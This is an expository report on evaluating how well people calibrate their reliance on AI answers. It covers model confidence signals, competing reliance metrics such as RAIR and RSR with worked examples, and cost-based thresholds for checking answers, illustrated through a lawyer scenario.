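Adding propensity ratings improves predictions only slightly. One test used 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text supplied, so a tendency to answer without knowing should matter a lot. Adding a rating for this tendency to the 18 demand ratings raised the average AUC from 0.673 to 0.689 for models with a neutral prompt. On six ordinary benchmarks, three propensity ratings made no detectable difference when the assessor had trained on questions from the same benchmarks. On benchmarks outside its training, they raised the AUC by 0.019 on average and improved it for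 10 of 12 models. That gain is small compared with the drop from 0.84 to 0.75 that Zhou and colleagues' assessors showed on new benchmarks.

### Four ways to read a model's confidence

The model itself can also supply an estimate. For short answers, researchers use four main signals, each with its own requirements and weaknesses.

At each step of writing, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. An evaluator can combine the probabilities of the tokens in an answer to estimate the model's confidence in it. However, Moran and Whiting note in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) that not every provider supplies these probabilities in full. The probabilities are also less informative for models that reason before answering, because the reasoning may already have settled the answer. Different wordings of the same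 answer, such as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", split the probability between them, so the probability of one wording can understate the model's confidence. Yona and colleagues add that the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant tends to make it overconfident.

Another approach is to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true. This works with any model and takes one more request, but some models give nearly the same verdict every time. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) describes a test in which models choose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96% of its wrong answers, and DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its right ones. Gemini made only 24 errors on the test and DeepSeek-R1 only six, so the results don't show how well either would tell its right answers from its wrong ones on harder questions.

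An even simpler method is for the evaluator, or any user, to ask the model for its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. These numbers tend to be too high. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimated their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python coding tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, although the overestimates shrank in successive Claude models.

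The remaining signal is how far the model's answers agree when the evaluator asks the same question several times. The evaluator groups the answers by meaning and, if a share $p_c$ of them falls in group $c$, can measure disagreement with the semantic entropy, $-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$. For a question about the capital of Australia, ten identical answers give an entropy of 0, while seven answers of "Canberra" and three of "Sydney" give 0.61. Yona and colleagues cite an average AUC of 0.79 for this method over 30 combinations of model and task. The method multiplies the computation needed for each question and requires a way to match meanings, which is much harder for long answers. It also misses errors that the model repeats, since ten answers of "Sydney" would have an entropy of 0.

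A model can do well on one of these signals and badly on another. Cacioli compared 20 models on the keep-or-withdraw test and on stated confidence, and found that performance on one was unrelated to performance on the other. DeepSeek-R1, for example, withdrew almost all its right answers but had a respectable AUC of 0.77 when it stated its confidence as a number. Evaluators therefore need to test the signal users will see, in the form they will see it.

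### Why good calibration is not enough

Calibration is easier to achieve than discrimination between right and wrong answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.71 that answers 750 of 1,000 questions correctly. Withholding enough low-confidence answers to cut its error rate to 5% leaves only 360 of the correct ones.

A rough calculation that assumes bell-shaped distributions of confidence suggests that the 5% is a share of all 1,000 questions, including those the model no longer answers. If so, 50 of the 410 answers a user still sees are wrong, or 12%. PredictaBoard's error limits apply only to the requests the model still answers, and the error rate among those is what matters to someone reading the answers. Lowering that rate to 5% would mean withholding even more right answers.

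On the same reading, the cost of avoiding 200 errors depends heavily on the AUC:

| AUC | Right answers withheld, out of 750 |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 390 |
| 0.85 | about 210 |
| 0.95 or more | fewer than 38 |

Yona and colleagues consider an AUC of 0.95 far above anything yet reported for questions that depend heavily on knowledge. They recommend publishing the whole curve of errors against right answers lost, because a single AUC doesn't show how many right answers are lost at the error rate a user cares about.

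They also propose that a model should express doubt instead of withholding an answer, in words that match its internal confidence. The user then keeps all 750 right answers, but she still has to decide which answers to check. At an AUC of 0.71, checking every doubtful answer would mean checking 390 that were right. Keeping the right answers is often worth the extra checking, but expressing doubt doesn't make them any easier to identify.

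### What models reveal about their own limits

If models contained detailed information about their own abilities, better ways of eliciting it might remove much of this drawback. Moran and Whiting tested 20 models for such information on six benchmarks. Before each question, they asked the model whether it could answer correctly and accepted only yes or no.

Moran and Whiting then compared the models in pairs. Suppose Claude predicts that it can answer a question and Gemini predicts that it can't. If these predictions reflect each model's own abilities, Claude should succeed where Gemini fails more often than the reverse. They measured this tendency with a correlation, which can range from −1 to 1. It averaged only 0.037 on general-knowledge questions and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics. This weak relationship disappeared when they compared models of similar accuracy.

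An easier mathematics benchmark seemed to be an exception because, as the responses showed, models trained to reason were often solving the problem before saying whether they could solve it. This can produce a useful signal, but the model is checking an attempt it has already made rather than predicting whether it will succeed.

In a further test, individual models each answered the same yes-or-no question 20 times, and the share of yeses served as a confidence score. The score's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.73 across seven combinations of model and benchmark. The average judgement of all the models predicted success better in six of the seven cases and nearly tied in the seventh. A model's answer about its own ability mostly reflects how hard models in general rate the question.

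These results support the view that models are poor at telling which requests they will succeed on, and most of the AUCs fall below the usual published range of 0.70 to 0.85. But yes-or-no answers given before an attempt are a demanding test. On legal questions, the model's reasoning contained useful information that its yes-or-no answers left out. A simple classifier that counted features of that reasoning, such as "maybe" and "wait", had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.47 for the model's own judgements.

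A model may also have internal information that doesn't appear in its text. Probes are small classifiers that take as input the numbers a model computes as it processes a question. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compares probes trained to predict whether a model will be right from its own internal numbers with probes trained to predict the same thing from another model's. On the full set of questions, the two kinds of probe did about equally well.

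The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so one model's numbers could stand in for another's. When Ashuach and colleagues considered only questions on which the models differed, a model's own numbers had an advantage of about 5% in predicting its success on factual questions, and none in mathematics. The main experiments used small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but a check on a larger model found the same pattern.

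That is evidence against the strongest reading of Moran and Whiting's title, but it concerns internal numbers that users cannot see. Outsiders can still get most of the predictive power. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting when Llama3-70B would be right. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares a probe with a separate model that read only the text produced before any answer appeared. The probe's AUC was 0.76 and the separate model's was 0.77, too close to say which predicted better.

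The best results for stated confidence are more encouraging. In March and April 2026, Cacioli asked 33 models to answer 1,500 multiple-choice questions and state their confidence in each answer. AUCs ranged from 0.50 for the smallest model to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6. Average AUCs were highest for applied and professional subjects (0.75) and lowest for formal reasoning and natural science (about 0.66). The data cover one benchmark and one prompt, and Cacioli warns that the differences between subjects are unreliable for individual models. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.92 for GPT-5, which is above the usual range, but this was a pilot study, and the smaller GPT-5-nano scored only 0.64.

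A higher AUC doesn't always mean a model's remaining errors have become easier to spot. Cacioli examined questions that older models had answered wrongly with high confidence. When Claude Opus 4.5 repeated Opus 4.1's errors, its average confidence was lower, at 81 instead of 89. Gemma 4 31B corrected 83% of its predecessor's confident errors, but stated an average confidence of 91 on its new errors. Both models had higher AUCs than their predecessors. A Gemma user would see fewer errors, but would get little warning of the ones that remained.

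Training can also help. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) reports AUCs of about 0.75 after training aimed at this skill, up from 0.60 for one of the models. Even so, most of the evidence suggests that a user who accepted only confident answers would still accept many wrong ones or discard many right ones. A signal that separates right answers from wrong ones is equally useful to that user whether it reflects the model's private knowledge or the general difficulty of the question.

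### Judging users request by request

Predicting success on each request lets an evaluator judge reliance more precisely than a category average does. The model succeeds on 60% of lists on average, so by that measure no list meets the lawyer's 90% threshold. If the assessor's three groups hold up on new requests, 40 of every 100 lists meet it, because the model succeeds on 95% of those 40. A lawyer who accepts those 40 unchecked and verifies the other 60 is relying on the model sensibly, but an evaluator using the category average would count 40 cases of overreliance.

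A finer boundary can also reveal overreliance that a category average hides. Suppose the model gets 98 of 100 letters right, and an assessor identifies four that each have only a 50% chance of being right, while the other 96 are all correct. Accepting every letter looks sensible given the 98% average, but four of those acceptances fall outside the finer boundary.

Whether those four letters should count against the lawyer depends on what she could see. If the assessor's warning appeared beside each one, she ignored it. If the warning stayed on the company's servers and the four looked like all the other letters, her best guide was knowing that letters usually succeed, and she had no reason to treat these differently. The same applies to users in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, who never saw the models' internal confidence.

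An evaluator should therefore judge users only against predictions they could have made from the request, the answer, their past experience and any score on display. Signals hidden from users are useful for judging the product. In the example, showing the warning would have led a careful lawyer to check four letters and catch both errors. Because the lawyer couldn't see it, the errors aren't evidence that she was careless, but they are a reason to change what the screen shows.

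*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) explains that a user will misinterpret a badly calibrated score. On new benchmarks, the fine-tuned assessor in Zhou and colleagues' tests had an average calibration error of 0.12. An error of that size can make an 80% chance of success appear as 92%, which would lead the lawyer to accept an answer that falls short of her requirement. The evaluator has to check the score against actual results on the kinds of requests the lawyer sends before counting her acceptance as overreliance.

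## Scoring users' acceptance against correct and incorrect answers

The simplest data on what people accept come from experiments where each question has one correct answer, so advice is either right or wrong, and the user either follows it or doesn't. Raees and Papangelis give formulas for ten scores that researchers compute from such experiments, and the same behaviour can look careful on one score and reckless on another.

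### Answering before or after the advice

Most of these experiments use the judge-advisor design, in which the user (the judge) answers a question alone, sees the model's answer (the advice), and then keeps or changes the first answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) used this design with 249 people and multiple-choice logic questions. After choosing an answer, participants saw the question again with the AI's advice and a reminder of their own choice, which they could revise. The researchers set the advice to be right on four of the six questions in each scored batch.

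In a one-step design, the user sees the question and the advice together and answers once. The evaluator can count how often users give the model's right and wrong answers, but can't tell whether the advice changed anyone's mind. Someone who gives the model's wrong answer may have abandoned a right one because of the advice, or might have made the same mistake without it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that this difference matters, especially ethically, and they ask for an answer before the user sees the advice to detect it.

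However, asking users for their own answer before they see the model's makes the experiment less like ordinary use. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, note that in many real settings nobody makes an independent decision before the AI gives its advice. For example, a lawyer may ask a model for a list of court decisions so that she doesn't have to compile one herself.

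Giving a first answer may also change what people do next, because they may become attached to it. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance*, pooled six judge-advisor studies of more than 300 medical professionals. When the AI contradicted their first diagnosis, the professionals kept it 72% of the time. Some no doubt had good reasons, and others may have defended their diagnosis because they had just recorded it. The design can't separate the two, because it doesn't show what the same people would have decided if they had seen the advice at the start.

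Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed an image-classification experiment by Tejeda and colleagues that included both designs. People who had to answer before seeing the AI's advice followed it less often, and their final answers were less accurate. Buçinca and colleagues tested a compulsory first answer as one of three techniques for reducing overreliance, according to He and colleagues. People may therefore overrely on AI less in a judge-advisor experiment than they would at work.

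An evaluator can limit this problem by comparing users in the one-step design with a separate group who answer without AI. This comparison shows how much the advice changes accuracy on average, but not which users it persuaded on which questions. Tejeda and colleagues tried to fill that gap with a statistical model that infers people's reliance from one-step data.

### One user, 100 questions

Suppose a user answers 100 yes-or-no questions in the judge-advisor design, and the model is right on 80 of them. Cabitza and colleagues describe each case with three digits, which record whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer were right (1) or wrong (0). The user's results are:

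| Case | What happened | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | Both were right, and the user kept the answer | 50 |
| 011 | The user was wrong and switched to the model's right answer | 24 |
| 010 | The user was wrong and rejected the model's right answer | 6 |
| 101 | The user was right and rejected the model's wrong answer | 4 |
| 100 | The user was right and switched to the model's wrong answer | 6 |
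| 000 | Both were wrong, and the user kept the answer | 10 |

In the other two possible cases, 110 and 001, the user would abandon an answer that the model has just confirmed, which this user never does.

The user's first answers were right 60% of the time and the final answers 78% of the time, compared with 80% for the model alone. Advice changed 30 answers, 24 from wrong to right and six from right to wrong, which accounts for the gain of 18 points.

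### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the model's:

$$\text{agreement fraction} = \frac{\text{final answers that match the model's}}{\text{all answers}} = \frac{90}{100} = 90\%$$

That sounds like heavy reliance, but the user had already given 60 of those 90 answers before seeing any advice. The switch fraction leaves such questions out and counts only those on which the user and the model first disagreed:

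$$\text{switch fraction} = \frac{\text{switches to the model's answer}}{\text{initial disagreements}} = \frac{24+6}{24+6+4+6} = 75\%$$

This figure depends on the type of question. On multiple-choice questions, the user and the model could choose different wrong answers. If that happened on all ten questions in the last row, and the user then adopted the model's answer each time, the switch fraction would be 40 out of 50, or 80%.

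When the answers are numbers, people can also move part of the way towards the advice. The weight of advice measures how far they move:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}|}$$

Suppose the lawyer first values a claim at $40,000, the model estimates $60,000, and her final estimate is $55,000. She has moved $15,000 of the $20,000 between the first two estimates, so the weight of advice is 0.75. If her first estimate had matched the model's, the weight of advice would be undefined. On yes-or-no questions, it can only be 0 or 1 for each disagreement, and its average across disagreements is the switch fraction.

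These three scores measure how much the advice influenced the user, without using the answer key. Someone who switched answers on 30 disagreements chosen at random would get the same scores as this user.

### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

The most direct way to bring in the answer key is to ask how often the user ended up with the model's wrong answers, and how often the user turned down its right ones:

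$$\text{overreliance rate} = \frac{\text{wrong advice accepted}}{\text{all wrong advice}} = \frac{6+10}{20} = 80\%$$

$$\text{underreliance rate} = \frac{\text{right advice rejected}}{\text{all right advice}} = \frac{6}{80} = 7.5\%$$

Overreliance here has the narrow sense of accepting a wrong answer. Both rates can be measured in a one-step design because neither depends on the user's first answer.

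Other researchers calculate overreliance and underreliance differently. Raees and Papangelis count overreliance only when the user abandoned a correct first answer because of the advice, and they divide that count by the number of initial disagreements. This user did so six times in 40 disagreements, for a rate of 15%. The underreliance rate in their formulas has the same denominator and is also 15%.

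The user's overreliance is therefore more than ten times as high as their underreliance under one pair of formulas and equal to it under the other. Two papers could report overreliance rates of 80% and 15% for identical behaviour, so either rate is hard to interpret unless the paper also states the denominator.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues exclude every question on which the user's first answer matched the model's advice. If the user then keeps the answer, there is no way to tell whether the user relied on the model or on their own judgment. If the user abandons it, Schemmer and colleagues doubt that this should be called reliance.

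They divide the remaining questions into two groups. Relative AI reliance, or RAIR, covers those on which the user was first wrong and the model was right. It is the share on which the user switched to the right answer:

$$RAIR = \frac{n_{011}}{n_{011}+n_{010}} = \frac{24}{24+6} = 0.80$$

Relative self-reliance, or RSR, covers the questions on which the user was first right and the model was wrong. It is the share on which the user kept the right answer:

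$$RSR = \frac{n_{101}}{n_{101}+n_{100}} = \frac{4}{4+6} = 0.40$$

A user who always chose correctly between the two answers would score 1 on both. Schemmer and colleagues regard that as a theoretical goal that people are unlikely to reach.

The two scores mean little separately, because someone who switched on every disagreement would have a perfect RAIR of 1 but an RSR of 0, and someone who never switched would have the reverse. A user who switches at random on a share $s$ of disagreements has an expected RAIR of $s$ and an expected RSR of $1-s$, which add up to 1. The user in the example has a total of 1.2, which shows a slight ability to tell when the model is right.

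The same sum casts doubt on one conclusion that Schemmer and colleagues draw from their experiment, in which 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake with advice from a simple text classifier. Participants who saw only the advice had an RSR of 72% and a RAIR of 30%. Schemmer and colleagues take the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But an RSR of 72% means that participants switched on 28% of the questions where switching was a mistake, compared with 30% of those where it would have helped. They were generally reluctant to switch, and only slightly more willing when the advice was right.

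Other participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the classifier. They switched on 39% of the questions where they should have (an RAIR of 39%) and on 31% of those where they shouldn't have (an RSR of 69%). Highlighting may have helped people choose when to switch, since RAIR was higher than in the first group and RSR was not significantly different, but the rise in RAIR was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

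RSR is difficult to measure for a reliable model because the model makes few errors. In the 100-question example, RSR depends on just ten questions, and the 95% Wilson interval around 4 out of 10 runs from 17% to 69%. Schemmer and colleagues used a classifier that was 86% accurate overall, but to include more errors, they showed each participant eight reviews that it had got right and eight that it had got wrong. The final accuracy in the experiment, 54% to 56%, therefore does not show how well people would do with the same classifier on an ordinary mix of reviews.

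### Three labels for the same case

Raees and Papangelis sort these ways of scoring into three views. The traditional view compares the final answer with the advice and ignores the first answer. The appropriateness view is the one behind RAIR and RSR. In the dominance view, which Cabitza and other colleagues proposed in 2023, the question is whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental. The views label the eight possible cases as follows:

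| Case | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial reliance |
| 011 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
| 010 | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| 101 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| 100 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
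| 000 | Overreliance | Not scored | Detrimental reliance |
| 110 | Underreliance | Not scored | Detrimental underreliance |
| 001 | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial underreliance |

The second row is the most confusing. When the user corrects a mistake by following good advice, this counts as beneficial overreliance under the dominance view. "Overreliance" here means that the user gave up their own answer for the machine's, and it doesn't imply an error.

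Of the 100 questions, 16 count as overreliance under the traditional view and 30 under the dominance view, 24 of them beneficial. Only six count under the appropriateness view, because Schemmer and colleagues use "overreliance" as another name for incorrect AI reliance. The traditional view also counts the ten questions on which the user and the model were both wrong, because the user accepted the model's error, whereas the appropriateness view leaves them out because the advice changed nothing.

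Cabitza and colleagues have since proposed a single score for appropriate reliance that also uses confidence. Participants rate their confidence from 1 to 6 before and after the advice. When the user and the model agree throughout, the case counts as a success only if confidence moves in the right direction, up when both are right (↑) or down when both are wrong (↓):

$$AR = \frac{n_{011}+n_{101}+n_{001}+n_{000}^{\downarrow}+n_{111}^{\uparrow}}{N}$$

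The user in the example would score 28% if their confidence never moved and 88% if it always moved in the right direction. The answers are the same in both cases, so most of the score depends on the confidence ratings.

The average across the six medical studies was 0.28, which Cabitza and colleagues classify as poor. However, a low score can mean either that users handled the advice badly or that they had little need of it. For example, if a doctor makes 100 correct diagnoses with full confidence and the AI confirms every one, her confidence can't rise above the maximum of 6. She therefore scores 0, which is "insufficient" on their scale.

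### Why more acceptance can raise accuracy

The accuracy of final answers can rise even when users reject less of the wrong advice, yet many studies report this accuracy and treat a rise as evidence of better reliance. In the 100-question example, accepting all the advice would have raised the user's final accuracy from 78% to 80%, but it would also have raised the share of wrong advice accepted from 80% to 100% and lowered RSR from 0.40 to 0.

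Schoeffer and colleagues derive the general relationship for yes-or-no questions. Suppose a model is right with probability $p$, and a user accepts a share $A$ of its answers without any ability to tell right ones from wrong ones. The final answer is right if the user accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice, so the expected accuracy is

$$Ap + (1-A)(1-p) = (1-p) + (2p-1)A$$

If the model is right more than half the time, $2p-1$ is positive and users' accuracy rises steadily with acceptance. With the 80% model, a user who accepts answers at random will be right 50% of the time if they accept half of them and 74% of the time if they accept 90%. A more persuasive interface could therefore raise accuracy by 24 points without making users any better at recognising errors.

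This formula gives a baseline of 74% for the user in the example, who also accepted 90% of the advice. The user was right 78% of the time, so choosing which answers to reject added only four points over rejecting at random. Rejecting a wrong answer adds one point to the model's 80%, and rejecting a right answer subtracts one. The user rejected four wrong answers and six right ones, which gives $80+4-6=78$. Ten random rejections would be expected to catch only two wrong answers. The user caught twice that many but was still less accurate than the model alone.

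With ten rejections, the user's accuracy could have been anywhere from 70%, if all ten rejected answers were right, to 90%, if all ten were wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues define the quality of reliance as the position of the user's actual accuracy within this range. An accuracy of 78% gives a score of $(78-70)/(90-70)=0.4$. The score expected from chance differs between models, although Schoeffer and colleagues present the score as comparable across them. Someone who accepts 90% of answers at random would score 0.2 on average with the 80% model and 0.4 with a 60% model. An evaluator should therefore compare a score with the chance score for the same model, not with a score from a study of another model.

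Two changes to a product can produce the same accuracy but have opposite effects on reliance, which a study that reported only accuracy would miss. Suppose one redesign leads the user in the example to accept all of the model's answers, and another helps the user keep six correct first answers instead of four when the model is wrong. Both raise accuracy to 80%, but the first raises the overreliance rate to 100% and the second lowers it to 70%.

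Schoeffer and colleagues find a real case, in an experiment by Liu and colleagues, of people accepting most of an AI's advice while barely distinguishing correct advice from incorrect. The AI was right about 67% of the time. Participants accepted 86% of its advice, and 61.5% of their final answers were right. By the formula above, accepting the same share at random would have given about 62.5%.

Even when users' final answers are more accurate than the model's, the improvement can be luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that someone who accepts seven of ten answers at random from a model that is 70% accurate has an 18% chance of beating it. Longer tests don't always prevent this. Someone who accepts 95 of 100 answers at random from a model that is 60% accurate has about a 31% chance of beating it, because the result depends on only five rejections. Studies that claim people and a model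 did better together than the model alone should therefore report how many answers people rejected.

### What researchers have measured so far

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, most of them published between 2023 and 2025, and found no agreed set of scores. Ten experiments used the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. The most common score was final accuracy, which 16 experiments used. Thirteen reported an overreliance rate but only eight reported an underreliance rate, so many could not have shown whether attempts to reduce overreliance made people reject more correct advice.

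These figures probably make the field look more orderly than it is, because Raees and Papangelis left out experiments that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. The 22 they included had all at least tried to separate appropriate reliance from reliance in general.

The people and systems in these experiments also differ from those an evaluator of language models would care about. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, mostly paid online workers, on tasks such as identifying birds, solving mazes or deciding on loans. Seven used simulated AI systems, with advice that the researchers wrote or arranged. Simulation lets researchers control when the advice is wrong, but the mistakes may not resemble those of a real model. Most of the real systems were classifiers that pick from a short list of labels, so people could only accept or reject their output. Someone who asks a language model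 for a letter can also keep half of it and rewrite the rest, so evaluators also need measures based on edits.

Twenty of the experiments used the judge-advisor design, at least in part, and four used the one-step design. Most of what researchers know about RAIR, RSR and switching therefore comes from people who had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice. Few of the experiments lasted long enough to show whether people's reliance changed as they gained experience with the system.

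### Judging with hindsight

Fok and Weld's objections to outcome grading apply to every score here that uses the answer key. A user who makes 24 correct switches gets the same RAIR credit for them whether they looked up each answer first or tossed a coin, and an accepted wrong answer raises the overreliance rate equally whether the user checked it carefully or not at all.

The scores also don't depend on whether anyone could have spotted the errors. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people can learn to recognise, from random ones, which don't. Suppose the model's 20 errors are random, and nothing in the questions, the answers or the user's own knowledge indicates which answers are wrong. If all wrong answers are equally harmful and the user can't check them, the user does best by accepting everything, because the model is right 80% of the time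 and the user only 60%. Accepting everything gives an overreliance rate of 100% and an RSR of 0, the worst possible score on each.

Now suppose that all 20 errors concern shipping law, and the user has already seen the model fail on that subject many times. Accepting every answer would then be careless, but the scores would be the same.

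## How much reliance a given accuracy warrants

Whether someone should accept every answer from a model that is right 80% of the time depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and how much effort it would take to catch it. An evaluator who puts figures on both can calculate the reliability above which checking is no longer worth the effort. So far, this report has only assumed that the lawyer requires 90% reliability before using an answer unchecked.

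### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a right answer is worth $V$ to the lawyer, and a wrong answer that she accepts costs her $L$. Checking an answer costs $c$ and catches a share $d$ of errors. When she catches one, she discards the answer and gets nothing for it. Assume also that her checks never lead her to reject a right answer. If the model's reliability on the task is $p$, her average payoffs per request are

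$$\text{unchecked} = pV - (1-p)L$$

$$\text{checked} = pV - (1-p)(1-d)L - c$$

Checking is the better choice when the losses it prevents exceed its cost:

$$(1-p)\,d\,L > c, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p < 1 - \frac{c}{dL}$$

The value of a right answer drops out, because she gets it whether or not she checks.

Let $V = 20$, $L = 50$ and $c = 2$, all in dollars, and let $d = 0.8$. The bar for skipping the check is then $1 - 2/40$, or 95%. The table applies this bar to the lawyer's letters and lists, and to a third task, summarizing contracts, which the model gets right 90% of the time.

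| Task | Reliability | Payoff unchecked | Payoff checked | Gain from skipping the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 98% | 18.6 | 17.4 | 1.2 |
| Contract summaries | 90% | 13 | 15 | −2 |
| Lists of decisions | 60% | −8 | 6 | −14 |

An unchecked list costs her 8 dollars on average, but a checked one is still worth 6 dollars. With these figures, checked answers are worth having if the model is right more than 40% of the time.

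The accuracy needed to justify reliance depends heavily on the cost of a mistake. If a false citation in a court brief costs 2,000 dollars instead of 50, the required accuracy for lists rises to 99.875%. An evaluator would need about 2,400 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that a model meets it. If a mistake costs only 10 dollars to fix, the required accuracy falls to 75%.

Making answers easier to check also raises the accuracy an AI needs before users should skip the check. Fok and Weld argue that an AI's explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it makes the answer easier to verify. For example, deciding whether a maze has a way out normally requires solving it, but a person can quickly follow a path the AI has drawn. Of the 29 results in their table, only five clearly show explanations helping people and AI together do better than either alone, and in all five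 the explanation allowed verification. If an aid cut the cost of the lawyer's check from 2 dollars to 50 cents, the accuracy she should require before skipping it would rise to 98.75%, so she should then check even her letters.

It is easy to overestimate what share of errors people catch. *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen* (2026) found that 639 participants caught an average of 54% of 12 planted errors, which included fabricated citations. At that rate, the lawyer's bar would fall to 92.6%, because checking is less worthwhile when it catches fewer errors. She would still be worse off, since a checked list would be worth 80 cents instead of 6 dollars.

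Real checks also reject some right answers. If the lawyer wrongly discards 5% of them, at a loss of 20 dollars each, the threshold for accepting answers unchecked falls to 92.7%. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) sets separate limits on wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers, and describes an algorithm that learns which check to use on each answer from several that differ in cost and quality. The lawyer could make a similar choice herself. Suppose a thorough check costs 5 dollars and catches every error. It is better than the quick check when reliability is below 70%, so she should accept letters unchecked, skim the contract summaries, and go through the lists line by line.

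### The acceptance curve

An acceptance curve shows how often a user accepts answers without checking them at each level of model reliability, with one point for each kind of task. For a user who follows the payoffs above, the curve jumps from 0% to 100% when reliability reaches 95%.

Suppose the lawyer instead accepts 90% of answers unchecked on all three tasks, so that her curve is flat. For every 100 requests of each kind, she loses the following amounts compared with the best choice:

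| Task | Best choice | Her mistakes | Loss in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Skip every check | 10 needless checks | 12 |
| Contract summaries | Check every answer | 90 missing checks | 180 |
| Lists of decisions | Check every answer | 90 missing checks | 1,260 |

The same habit is nearly harmless with letters but very expensive with lists, which account for 87% of the total loss of 1,452 dollars.

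Skipping a needed check can also cost the lawyer far more than making a needless one. A needless check costs her at most the 2 dollars she spends on it, whereas skipping a needed one would cost her 38 dollars if the model were always wrong. Near the bar, either mistake costs little. At 94% reliability, skipping a check costs her only 40 cents on average, although it counts as overreliance just as much as skipping one at 60%. An evaluator should therefore report both the curve and the loss at each point on it.

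The bar also depends on whose losses the evaluator counts. If the client bears nine-tenths of the cost of a mistake, the lawyer's own $L$ is 5 dollars and her bar falls to 50%. She is then better off accepting the lists unchecked, even though the client would want every one checked. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) raises a similar problem with experiments, where participants who seem to follow a bad rule may value the outcomes differently from the researchers.

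### When the user could do the job herself

The lawyer also has the option of doing the job without the model. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, analyse a user who either accepts an AI's recommendation or solves the task alone. If she is right with probability $a$ when she works alone, and the work costs her $s$, accepting is at least as good when

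$$pV - (1-p)L \;\geq\; aV - (1-a)L - s, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p \;\geq\; a - \frac{s}{V+L}$$

Bansal and colleagues write this threshold as $a - \lambda/(1+\beta)$, where $\lambda$ is the effort the work takes and $\beta$ is the penalty for a mistake, both measured in multiples of $V$. If the work took no effort, the threshold would match Fok and Weld's rule of relying on whoever is more likely to be right. Because it does take effort, it can be sensible for users to accept answers from a model that is less accurate than they are.

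The lawyer is right 90% of the time on her own. If each job takes 10 dollars' worth of her time, working alone is worth $0.9 \times 20 - 0.1 \times 50 - 10 = 3$ dollars per job, and she should accept the model's answer if its accuracy is above $0.9 - 10/70$, or about 76%. She should therefore accept the contract summaries unchecked, which the earlier calculation ruled out.

The two calculations give different results because the user in Bansal and colleagues' analysis can't quickly check the model's answer. With all three options available, the lawyer should do the job herself when the model's reliability is below 50%, check its answers when it is between 50% and 95%, and accept them unchecked when it is above 95%. An evaluator who leaves out an option that users have will miscalculate how reliable a model must be before they should rely on it.

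These ranges also depend on how well she checks. If she catches only 54% of errors, a checked list is worth 80 cents, so she would do better to compile the list herself. Her own accuracy probably varies between tasks too, although Bansal and colleagues assume for simplicity that it doesn't. On points of law she knows well, the model must be more accurate to justify accepting its answer.

### Judging before or after the fact

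The lawyer does better on average by accepting all 100 letters unchecked, even though about two of them will be wrong. Skipping the checks saves 200 dollars, and the errors they would have caught cost 80 dollars on average. An evaluator who judges the decision by what the lawyer could have known beforehand finds no overreliance, but one who scores it afterwards finds an overreliance rate of 100%, because the lawyer accepted every wrong letter.

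Scoring after the fact can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. Guo and colleagues point out that when people with an AI's help do worse than the AI alone, the natural conclusion is that they should have relied on it more. Yet researchers who sort the mistakes in such experiments often attribute most of the lost performance to people accepting wrong advice, and so blame overreliance. The earlier user who answered 100 yes-or-no questions would look overreliant by that count, even though accepting all of the AI's answers would have made them more accurate.

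High scores for reliance, judged after the fact, don't guarantee good results either. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both of them tell perfectly when it is right. With its help, Avery reaches 82% and Blake 55%. Both get near-perfect scores for reliance because they accept the AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones.

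The case for counting afterwards is still strong. The evaluator doesn't have to guess how much harm a mistake would do or how many errors a check would catch, and people can reasonably disagree about both. The count also records actual harm, since a client who receives a wrong letter is just as badly off even if the lawyer followed a sensible policy. For tasks without an answer key, Ibrahim and colleagues propose a version that defines overreliance as relying on the model and failing to achieve the desired outcome.

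An evaluator who judges reliance before the outcome is known should still count accepted errors to check the reliability estimate. If the estimated error rate was 2% but 6% of a large number of accepted letters are wrong, then either the estimate was bad or the lawyer's letters are harder than the ones in the test.

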